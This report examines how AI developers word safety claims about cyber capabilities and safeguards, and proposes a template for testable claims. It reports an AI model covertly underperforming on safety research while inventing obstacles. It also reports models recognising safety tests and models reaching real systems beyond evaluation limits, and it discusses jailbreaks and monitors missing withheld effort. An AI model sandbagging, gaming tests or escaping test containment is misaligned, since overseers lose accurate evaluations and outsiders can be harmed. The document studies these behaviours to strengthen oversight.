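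In September the security evaluator Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and found that it could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the abilities observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This may well still be true, since it describes what Irregular saw on its own targets, and Zero Energy had some protections switched off. But anyone who took it to mean that GPT-6 Astra can't break into hardened networks had reason to doubt that less than three months later.

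The 2024 template has also become dated. Goemans and colleagues focused on how much a model could help a human attacker, and described attacks by AI systems acting alone as speculative. They also wrote that no language model had yet led to new kinds of cyberattack. According to Thesis9, AISI found that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. A developer who copied the template today without updating its list of risks would leave out the ability that Zero Energy measured.

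### "Our tests would have shown it"

An inability argument must also claim that a model with the dangerous ability would have shown it in the tests. This claim can be wrong if the testers didn't try hard enough to draw the ability out. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving the model tools, improving its instructions and training it further on similar tasks, until more effort barely improves its performance.

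The computing budget alone can decide the result. On its earlier ranges, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. Raising it required no special skill from the person running the model. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run cost about $50, or about 22 million tokens at the same price per token. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would probably have seen few or no successes, and might have reported that the model couldn't complete the range.

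A failed run is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task, just as a failed attack is weak evidence that a system is secure. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting, and describes the successful results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

#### Models that hold back

Tests can also fail because the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but they included it as a possible problem for later systems.

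On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, and it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16 percent when they were described as research to make models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company didn't find its exact cause.

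This doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra hid a dangerous ability from evaluators. The tasks were research work, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about that work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. A drop from 16 to 10 percent also leaves most of the ability visible. It could keep a model below a threshold it would otherwise have just crossed, but a drop that size couldn't make a model that always succeeds appear unable to do the tasks.

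The finding refutes the assumption that a developer would notice a model withholding effort. OpenAI lists monitoring everything GPT-6 Astra does, including its written reasoning, as a safeguard for using the model internally. It may still catch more obvious misbehaviour, but the finding is a serious reason to doubt any safety case that relies on such monitoring to detect withheld effort.

OpenAI also reported in late 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers would see misbehaviour in 0.1 percent of tests, a tenth of the true rate. If the model recognised every test, they would see none, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use, but the developer has to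 show that it does.

Goemans and colleagues suggest training a model on examples of the task done well, which should bring out an ability that it is hiding. They note that this could fail if the examples are poor, or if the model is better at a method that the evaluators didn't think of. An attacker may also have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws.

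### "The test environment contains it"

Evaluators can let a model attack freely only if the attacks can't reach anyone outside the test. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. OpenAI reported that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests by outside evaluators, including cyber-range tests that AISI ran with internet access. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use.

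These incidents show that a test environment does not always keep a model's actions inside it. Such failures can affect outsiders. They can also distort test results, because a model that can reach the internet may find a solution there instead of working it out.

AISI kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs. A claim that rests on a missing connection is much stronger than one that rests on a model following its instructions, because someone can check the connection before the test starts. But even though experts had reviewed the network design, the router mistake in Zero Energy let the models move between parts of the network that were meant to be separate, although they didn't escape. A containment claim should therefore describe what a check of the network found rather than how the network was designed.

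### Putting numbers on confidence

A claim such as "deploying this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" is either true or false, but a manager deciding on a release also needs to know how sure its authors are. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate this confidence for part of the cyber template, using a method called Assurance 2.0. Its users first build an argument in which every step follows logically and every assumption is written out. They then search for defeaters, try to resolve them, and decide whether the remaining doubts, which they list, are acceptable. They give a numerical confidence only to an argument that has passed the logical checks.

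The example with the seven-day deadline shows how the numbers combine. Barrett and colleagues assume, for illustration, a 60 percent chance that the company detects a new attack type within a day, a 90 percent chance that the next step works, and an 80 percent chance that the company takes the model offline in time. If the three are independent and nothing else can go wrong, confidence in the whole claim is

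0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.432, or about 43 percent.

A more cautious method adds up the doubts of 40, 10 and 20 percent, so confidence is at least 100 − 70 = 30 percent. This sum is exact when no two of the doubts can be true together, and otherwise the real figure is higher than 30 percent. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the sum is exact when the doubts are independent.

With either method, confidence falls quickly as the argument grows. Barrett and colleagues calculate that a fragment with seven parts needs 99.3 percent confidence in each part to reach 95 percent overall. By the same calculation, an argument with 100 parts would need about 99.95 percent in each. To support a claim of only a one in a million chance of being wrong, the doubt about each of the seven parts could be no more than about one in seven million. One of those parts is a prediction that executives will shut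 down a profitable product within a day, which nobody can predict with that much confidence.

#### Where the numbers come from

Barrett and colleagues also needed a source for the probabilities. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini, which played 40 kinds of expert, such as economists and policy analysts. The process ended when the estimates were close enough together, or after the fifth round.

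To check the method, they gave the panel 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, though its forecasts were less extreme. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. If half of the events happen, someone who answers "50 percent" every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell likely events from unlikely ones.

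The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. Seven estimates fell between 62 and 73 percent. Two of these seven defeaters were that new attacks could spread faster than monitoring can catch them (71 percent) and that evaluators under pressure might choose tasks that suit the developer (66 percent). The eighth defeater, that a scheming model could get past the extra training meant to reveal its abilities, was put at 19 percent.

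If the eight estimates were right and the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about one in 3,700. The bare template would therefore give very little support to its top claim. Barrett and colleagues expect further work to resolve or reduce most of the defeaters, so the figure doesn't predict how a finished case would fare.

When Barrett and colleagues repeated the process, the estimates changed by only four to seven percentage points. This shows only that the panel is consistent, though they take it as a sign of reliability. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and probably the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 people. The model's knowledge also ended in October 2023, so its 19 percent estimate for scheming could not reflect anything researchers have learned since.

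Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and one positively. The developers of Assurance 2.0 themselves say the absolute values mean little and recommend using them only for comparisons.

#### What the exercise was good for

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the numbers were hard to justify but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case. Writing out each assumption shows reviewers what to check. For example, the seven-day claim depends on one step following another without delay, which is easy to overlook in ordinary prose. Rough probabilities also help a developer decide which doubts to work on first, based on how much each one matters and how much effort it would take to resolve.

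They recommend three rounds of criticism to find the doubts, one by the team that writes the case, one by colleagues who did not work on it, and one by outsiders. The critics' job is to show that the argument fails, which is close to what Leveson asked for.

They also describe a trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in it, which applies to any near-impossibility claim. A developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk and have little confidence in the argument, or claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is below a stated percentage and have more confidence. The second claim sounds weaker but may give a decision-maker better grounds for releasing the system.

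### A failed component and a failed case

Most of the documents in this debate are not safety cases for real products. Goemans and colleagues offer a template and state that it doesn't guarantee safety. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes a sketch of an inability case, with a warning that its structure might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems. The fragment that Barrett and colleagues analysed uses hypothetical details. The reports by AISI and Irregular contain test results that could serve as evidence in a safety case, but no argument that a product is safe to release. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies mention safety cases, as Feakins and colleagues note, but are not safety cases themselves.

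Zero Energy therefore defeated a kind of claim that safety cases have used as a component, but it didn't defeat a published safety case. Under Assurance 2.0, a defeater that breaks one necessary step leaves every claim above that step unsupported, but doesn't make those claims false. The developer may be able to repair the argument or replace it.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra is an example. The company could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, and rated it at the Critical level. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards on risky cybersecurity help and gave a more permissive version only to approved users, whom it continues to monitor. This amounts to a control argument. AISI ran its tests without those safeguards, so the Zero Energy results show why OpenAI needs a control argument but not whether that argument is sound. Judging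 that requires attacks on the safeguards, such as jailbreak tests.

A safety case can also fail long before anything goes wrong. The Nimrod safety case had no sound support for its conclusion when it was finished, but the aircraft kept flying for more than a year afterwards. A critical reader could have found the gaps at any time during that year, before the fire.

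## How people understand strong security claims

People who write safety cases expect readers to check them, but most people who come across a security claim read one sentence and then decide whether to change a setting. A short, confident sentence may serve these readers better than an accurate paragraph, depending on what they take it to mean and what happens if it is wrong.

### The case for simple, strong advice

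When Microsoft published its 99.9 percent slogan in 2019, about nine in ten of its business accounts had no MFA, and most break-ins came from guessed or reused passwords. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that under 10 percent of Google users had 2FA in 2018 and under 1 percent of Dropbox users had it in 2016. (2FA, two-factor authentication, is MFA with exactly two proofs.) A survey in late 2017 found that more than half of Americans had never heard of 2FA (9to5Mac, 2018). Researchers who deliberately recruited technically able students found instead that many of them thought their passwords were good enough. A message full of exceptions could easily give such people a reason to do nothing.

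A simple calculation also supports blunt wording. Suppose 100,000 people without MFA see a prompt, and a blunt version persuades 1,300 of them to turn it on while a qualified version persuades 1,000. At the break-in rates Microsoft measured in 2022, the extra 300 users would avoid about three break-ins in five months. The blunt prompt would cancel that benefit only if it made all 1,300 users careless enough to raise their risk about thirtyfold.

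This assumes that the blunt prompt persuades more people, but there is little evidence for that. In the best experiment on wording, Golla and colleagues showed 697,212 US Facebook users one of nine prompts to turn on 2FA, each combining one of three headlines with one of three short texts. About 1 percent of users clicked on the neutral version. The headline "You can increase your protection against account hacking" raised clicks by 33 percent, while one that presented security as Facebook's responsibility made no clear difference. Explaining that Facebook would ask for a code when it detected an unfamiliar device raised clicks by 28 percent. Telling users that setup took only a few minutes had no effect.

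The experiment shows that advice can be simple and effective without overstating anything. The most successful headline promised only more protection, and explaining how 2FA works attracted users. The gains were small in absolute terms, since even the best headline and text together would bring the share who clicked to only about 1.7 percent. None of the prompts made a numerical promise such as "99.9 percent" or mentioned a weakness such as SIM swaps, so the effect of doing either is unknown.

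MFA adoption among Microsoft's business customers rose steeply after the slogan appeared, but the slogan may not have caused the rise. Microsoft also began turning on MFA by default for new customers that autumn, which raises adoption regardless of the slogan.

### What readers take probability words to mean

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA office that produced such estimates, had meant odds of about 65 percent. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department reader had assumed much lower odds and was startled by this figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

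Kent proposed giving a few phrases fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean 93 percent, give or take about 6, and "probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the intended meaning, and Kent admitted this.

A later survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers supported both sides. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of people chose a number within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" passed easily, but "serious possibility" failed, with only 49 percent of analysts in that range. The policy officers, who read the reports, often took strong words to mean lower probabilities than the analysts who wrote the reports did. The most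 common reading of "undoubtedly" was 100 percent among analysts and 90 percent among policy officers.

#### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes a table defining its probability words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the words as defined. They asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and give their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each sentence was meant to convey. Among volunteers who could consult the table at any time, only 6 percent gave a range entirely above 90 percent for "very likely", which officially means more than 90 percent. More than half gave a range entirely above 10 percent for "very unlikely", which officially means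 less than 10 percent.

A larger study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives an average reading of 41 percent for "very unlikely".

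Organisations don't agree on the words either. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, compare official scales and also calculate ranges from the way a sample of Americans used the words:

| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | UK Defence Intelligence | American readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% | 75–100% |
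| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% | under 10% ("highly unlikely") | 0–15% |

Ho and colleagues tested the readers' ranges on people in Britain and Australia, whose best estimates fell within the readers' ranges more often than within the IPCC's. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the readers' ranges for the two extreme phrases are wider and so more likely to include any given estimate.

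#### Numbers beside the words

Readers understand a probability word much better when its numerical range is printed beside it than when the range is in a separate table. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and measured how far the ranges people assigned to the words overlapped with the official ones. The average overlap was 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent when the range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference. This may be partly because people don't look. In an earlier survey by Budescu's team, readers opened the table only one time in eight.

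The probability words may not be necessary. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people in which numerical ranges worked significantly better than words alone, whether or not the ranges were combined with words.

All of these scales are too coarse at the high end for many security claims. Kent's "almost certain" runs from 87 to 99 percent. A filter that stops 87 percent of attacks lets through 13 times as many as one that stops 99 percent, yet the same phrase would describe both, and 99.9 percent is above the phrase's range. No standard phrase separates a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, so anyone who means one of these has to write the number.

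None of these studies tested statements about security, so we can't tell what people take "nearly impossible to hack" to mean. If they take it less strongly than it is meant, as they do with "very likely", the slogan may mislead them less than its literal meaning suggests. But an honest developer who calls a failure "very unlikely" might then alarm readers more than the evidence warrants.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

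Companies may avoid stating limits because they expect customers to trust them less if they do. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments with 5,780 people that tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration. In a typical experiment, one group read only an estimate of the number of unemployed people in Britain. A second group also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

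The combined results of the four online experiments express each loss of trust as a fraction of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers differ:

| How the text stated uncertainty | Loss of trust in the number | Loss of trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a numerical range | 0.15 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| In words | 0.55 | 0.21 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.15 means that about 54 percent of the time, a random person who saw no uncertainty would trust the number more than a random person who saw the range. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. For the statement in words, it would be about 65 percent.

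The fifth experiment took place in a live BBC News article, where 1,531 readers answered questions about the unemployment rate. Some saw it as 3.9 percent and others as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Readers noticed the uncertainty in the second version but did not trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less. The word "estimated" alone did not make readers see the figure as significantly less certain. Readers may also miss a small qualifier such as "can" in "can block over 99.9 percent".

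A range probably does less damage because it limits how wrong the number could be, while "higher or lower" leaves the reader to guess. The sentence also drew explicit attention to the uncertainty, while the range simply stated it. The findings may not carry over fully to security, where the uncertainty is often about whether a new kind of attack will appear, and a vendor can't always give an honest range for that.

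#### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

Anne Marthe van der Bles, who led that study, also warned that reporting uncertain numbers as absolutes may cause "negative sentiment if people end up feeling misled" (quoted in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*).

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested something close to this. In November 2020 they asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One group read a confident statement that the vaccine was 60 percent effective. The other read a range of 50 to 70 percent, with an explanation of why nobody could be more precise. Both groups then learned that, according to the best research, the figure was closer to 40 percent.

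Before the correction, the two groups trusted the official equally, so the confident version had not increased trust. After it, trust fell in both groups, but it fell 0.34 standard deviations further among those who had read the confident version. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further. The cautious official lost less trust despite also being wrong, since the true figure lay outside the stated range.

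The scenario was hypothetical. The two announcements also differed in several phrases besides the range, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Results from other fields are mixed. Batteux and colleagues cite one study in which investors lost more trust in financial forecasters who had ignored uncertainty, and another, on geological forecasts, that found no such difference.

There is little evidence from security itself. Golla and colleagues mention interviews in which people didn't understand what a security key adds to a stronger password, and a university survey in which users found compulsory 2FA annoying but believed it made their accounts safer. Neither shows whether people who believe a strong promise become less careful, for example by approving a login request they didn't expect. The experiments on trust didn't measure this either, and none involved AI safeguards. Critics' fear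 that slogans make people careless is plausible, but it is still a guess, as is supporters' hope that slogans increase adoption.

### When an overstated claim counts as deception

Regulators sometimes act without waiting for such evidence. In November 2020 the US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced a settlement with the video-call company Zoom. Zoom's users had grown from 10 million to 300 million in four months of the pandemic. The FTC alleged that since at least 2016 Zoom had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" without providing it. End-to-end encryption prevents anyone outside a conversation, including the company carrying it, from reading it. According to the complaint, Zoom held keys that could have let it access customers' meetings.

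The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) notes that Zoom had admitted seven months earlier that it generally couldn't provide this kind of encryption, and that it allegedly used 128-bit keys instead of 256-bit ones. The claim about who held the keys mattered more than the claim about their length. Searching all 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys is far beyond any existing computer, but a company that has the key can decrypt the data without searching.

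The FTC alleged that Zoom's claims had given users "a false sense of security", especially those who discussed their health or finances. The commissioners voted three to two to settle the case, so no court ruled on the allegation. Zoom agreed to set up a security programme, have an outsider assess it every two years and stop misrepresenting its security.

Zoom's claim was open to this charge because it was precise. "End-to-end" has a definition, and anyone who knew where the keys were could see that Zoom didn't meet it. It would be harder to show that a company lied by calling its product "robust" or even "unbreakable" if it could later explain the word as Oracle did. Such enforcement could therefore push cautious companies towards vaguer claims, unless customers and regulators insist on precise ones.

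### Wording for a user and for a regulator

Almost everyone is better off with MFA on, so someone choosing an account setting can decide without knowing whether it cuts their risk by 99.2 or 99.9 percent. They need an instruction, a reason and perhaps one warning, for example: "Turn on two-step login. It stops most people who have stolen your password. If someone calls and asks for the code, hang up." The warning is useful because it tells the user what to do. Most users don't need a discussion of relayed logins, but it is useful to people who may face targeted attacks, such as activists, because they should choose a passkey.

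A regulator deciding whether a company may release an AI system doesn't need persuading to act, and may have to refuse the release. Small differences in the failure rate, such as the eightfold gap in remaining risk between those two MFA figures, matter much more across millions of users. The regulator needs the number and its range in the same sentence as any word such as "unlikely", along with the conditions of the measurement. The trust experiments suggest that a developer loses little trust by giving the range.

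A company can write for both readers if the short version of its claim follows from the long one. In a 2022 study, Microsoft reported that MFA reduced the risk of compromise by 98.56 percent for accounts whose passwords had leaked. "Stops most people who have your password" follows from that result, but "Blocks 99.9 percent of attacks" doesn't.

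## How to word a testable claim about an AI safeguard

A developer writing for a regulator has room to state the conditions of a claim, but still has to decide which ones matter. The outcome, system, attacker, measure and date are the minimum. Anyone who relies on a safeguard also needs to know where it is weak, how long the result stays current and what would make the developer take the claim back. Nine fields cover all of this:

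| Field | What the developer writes | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The outcome the safeguard should prevent, and how to recognise it | Readers extend a result about one danger to others |
| System | The product, version, settings and platform | Readers apply an old version's result to a new one |
| Attacker | Access, knowledge, skill, time and money | The developer dismisses every successful attack as out of scope |
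| Test | Who attacked, how, whether they could adapt, and who graded the results | A short list of old attacks looks like a serious attempt |
| Result | Counts, a rate with its range, and the share of harmless requests refused | A clean run looks like a failure rate of zero |
| Known gaps | Attacks that work, and attacks nobody tried | Customers rely on protection they don't have |
| Expiry | A date or event that ends the claim | People repeat the claim after conditions have changed |
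| Withdrawal | The observation that would make the developer take the claim back | The developer redefines its words after a break |
| Checker | Who outside the company can repeat the test or see the evidence | Only the seller can find an error |

### Harm, system and attacker

The harm field needs to be specific, because "cyberattacks" could include writing ransomware, testing your own company's defences or getting past a captcha. In a post about Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains how its cybersecurity filters should treat different kinds of request. They should block everything on a list of prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of water or power systems. For now they should also block "high-risk dual use" work, such as breaking into networks, although security professionals do this every day. They let through many requests for lower-risk work and should allow purely defensive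 tasks, such as fixing known flaws. Anthropic also lists activities outside the filters' scope, including fraud, game cheating and captcha solving, so getting Fable 5 to solve a captcha doesn't count as a failure of the filters the way getting it to write ransomware does.

Every claim should name the model version, because a new version can have better safeguards against one danger while staying weak against others. Of the jailbreaks an experienced tester assembled for FAR.AI, ten were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Timm and colleagues found at least about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. A claim should also state the model's settings. Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, so Timm and colleagues list the reasoning level they used for each model. They also date each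 test, giving the week of June 29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the week of July 13 for Grok 4.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attacker field should contain only limits that real attackers face. An outsider with an ordinary account can't retrain Fable 5, so its developer can fairly assume that nobody will. Assuming that attackers write in plain English would be unreasonable, because anyone can encode a request or turn it into a picture. Stating the limits in hours and dollars makes them concrete. If someone spends $10,000 to break a safeguard that the developer said would hold against $2,000, the claim still holds, but customers learn roughly where the protection ends.

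### Test and result

Developers who choose their own tests will be tempted to choose easy ones. The format can't prevent this, but it lets readers see which tests they chose. A test with 500 old prompts would look weak beside a competitor's test with 150 paid attackers.

Tests that outsiders design help more. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that all developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk. Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes every result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public tests with a new one that measures whether a model keeps refusing when attackers use common techniques. A developer still needs an open-ended test with attackers who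 can adapt.

The index also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The result field should include this measurement, because a filter can resist attacks partly by refusing too much, as Anthropic's first classifier prototype did.

Critics of numerical claims worry about false precision, and they are often right when a percentage is given without a range. If one of 200 attacks succeeds, the measured rate is 0.5 percent, but the 95 percent range runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 percent. Printing the range shows readers how uncertain the result is, which a phrase like "highly robust" can't do. The range covers only sampling error, so doubts about the grader or about more skilled attackers belong under known gaps. A probability based on judgement, like those Barrett and colleagues obtained from simulated experts, needs a label so that readers don't mistake it for a measurement.

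### Gaps, expiry, withdrawal and outside checks

Attackers can read a list of known gaps, but a developer can usually describe the type of gap without explaining how to exploit it. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report, sent AI companies the full version before publication, and offer it on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers. Keeping a gap secret protects less than it seems to, because attackers can look for it themselves and customers who don't know about it can't take precautions.

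The objection is right about some gaps, because a statement like "Our filter can't read Welsh" tells attackers how to get past the filter. A developer who finds a gap like that should fix it before publishing, or state publicly that unfixed gaps exist and show them to an outside checker in confidence.

An expiry date matters because attackers find new methods, which can weaken a safeguard even if it hasn't changed. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol. By early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave could cite a jailbreak that had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both findings can be true, but the second would have surprised a customer who took the first to mean lasting protection. A claim should expire on a fixed date or when the developer changes the model or its filters, whichever comes first.

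A withdrawal condition written in advance, such as "one method that gets usable answers to six of these eight questions", could have let outsiders settle a dispute that followed Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic may well have been right, but its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), described the model as "made safe for general use", and nobody can tell from that phrase what counts as a jailbreak.

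They would also need access to the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous outside assessment of the leading AI companies' safety and security practices. Until such audits are routine, the correct entry in the checker field will sometimes be "nobody outside the company". That entry is still useful, because a regulator can see from it how much depends on the developer's word.

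### Two claims rewritten

"MFA blocks 99.9 percent of attacks" could become:

> On Microsoft business accounts, MFA stops at least 98 percent of break-ins by attackers who already have the password. In 2022, attackers tried leaked passwords on 7,861 accounts with MFA, and by Microsoft's logs, MFA kept them out of 98.56 percent (95 percent confidence interval 98.3 to 98.8). The attackers were anyone who had obtained these passwords, and they could use any method. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 percent of cases and codes from the Authenticator app in 0.99 percent. The figures leave out break-ins that Microsoft couldn't see in its logs and attacks that don't need a password, such as session theft. This claim expires on December 31, 2023. Microsoft will withdraw it earlier if attackers get into 2.4 percent or more of a new sample of at least 5,000 such accounts. Only Microsoft has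 the logs needed to check the claim.

The measurements come from Meyer and colleagues, and the range is calculated from the number of accounts. The 98 percent minimum, the expiry date and the withdrawal condition are invented, because Microsoft set none. The withdrawal condition allows for chance variation. If MFA stopped 98 percent of these break-ins, it would fail for 2.4 percent or more of a 5,000-account sample only about 3 percent of the time.

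The rewritten claim is much longer than the slogan, and weaker. It would also have expired three years ago, so Microsoft would have had to repeat the measurement to keep using it. That would have been extra work, but customers would then know whether relayed logins had reduced the protection since 2022.

The second claim, "our model is robust to jailbreaks", is invented, and so are the model and every number in the rewritten version:

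| Field | Invented entry for a model called Larch 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Harm | Help with chemical or biological weapons, meaning usable answers to at least six of eight test questions with one method |
| System | Larch 2.1 in the public app, with default settings and the filters of November 20, 2026 |
| Attacker | One person with a paid account, a general description of the filters, 40 hours and $2,000 |
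| Test | 150 outside testers, free to adapt, with $20,000 for a success; two specialists graded each report |
| Result | No tester succeeded, so at most 2 percent of similar attackers would (95 percent confidence); the filters refused 0.4 percent of 20,000 ordinary requests (range 0.3 to 0.5) |
| Known gaps | Eleven testers got a usable answer to at least one question; nobody tested teams, automated search or languages other than English |
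| Expiry | March 1, 2027, or the next change to the model or filters |
| Withdrawal | One method that meets the harm definition within the attacker's limits and that an outside laboratory reproduces |
| Checker | Anyone with an account can try for the reward; the outside laboratory holds the questions and the full results |

For an advertisement, the developer could shorten this to "In November 2026, none of 150 paid testers found a general way to get weapons help from Larch 2.1." The table supports that claim but not "robust to jailbreaks", since eleven testers got at least one usable answer.

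The developer may also want to make a forecast, and the test supports a weaker one than most people would expect. Suppose an observer begins with no opinion about the success rate and then sees *n* testers fail. If all testers are equally likely to succeed, the chance that the next *m* will also fail is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If 150 testers have failed to break a safeguard, the chance that the next 16 will all fail too is 90 percent, but the chance that the next 100 will all fail is only 60 percent. A developer who claims 90 percent confidence about the next 100 needs other evidence, such as tests in which nobody broke similar systems.

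### Wording that developers have used

Anthropic has made several kinds of claim about its Fable and Mythos models, which share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Examples appear in the launch announcement, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), its system card for Fable 5.1, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) quotes another claim, about a new filter. The table lists the fields that each statement fills by itself, though the surrounding document may fill others. It also includes a statement by OpenAI and Gray Swan's results for an OpenAI model and a Google one. Because most of the examples come from one company, the table compares kinds of wording and doesn't rank developers.

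| Source, 2026 | Statement | Fields filled | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Fable 5 is "made safe for general use" | System | What "safe" means |
| Poireault, July | Fable 5's new filter blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases" | System, result, part of attacker | Which variations Anthropic tried |
| Anthropic, August | Catastrophic harm from known misalignment "is likely to be mitigated" | Harm | A number for "likely" |
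| OpenAI, August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra | Harm, system | What would settle the question |
| Anthropic, September | "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1" | Harm, system | How hard anyone looked |
| Anthropic, November | Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" | System, part of harm | Any result |
| Gray Swan, November | One attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4 percent of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent on Gemini 4 Neon | Harm, system, result, checker, part of test | A range for each rate |

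The claim of "over 99%" is the most precise of Anthropic's statements, and also the easiest to misread. It refers to the share of attempts with one jailbreak technique that a filter blocks. Anthropic trained the filter after the technique led the US government to impose export controls that took Fable 5 off the market within days of its launch. The figure does not mean that the filter blocks over 99% of all jailbreaks, and someone who kept repeating this one technique could still get through eventually.

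The statement about Fable 5.1 describes what Anthropic knew, so a jailbreak found later would not make it false. It would also be true if nobody had looked for one. Anthropic runs extensive tests and takes outside reports, and stating the number of testers and hours would turn the statement into evidence. "Critical" is the top level of Anthropic's severity scale, so the statement would still be true if Anthropic knew of jailbreaks one level lower.

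The *Risk Report* concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Some of its wording is unusually modest for a company describing its own product. One heading states that catastrophic harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if such misalignment exists. The limitations section warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

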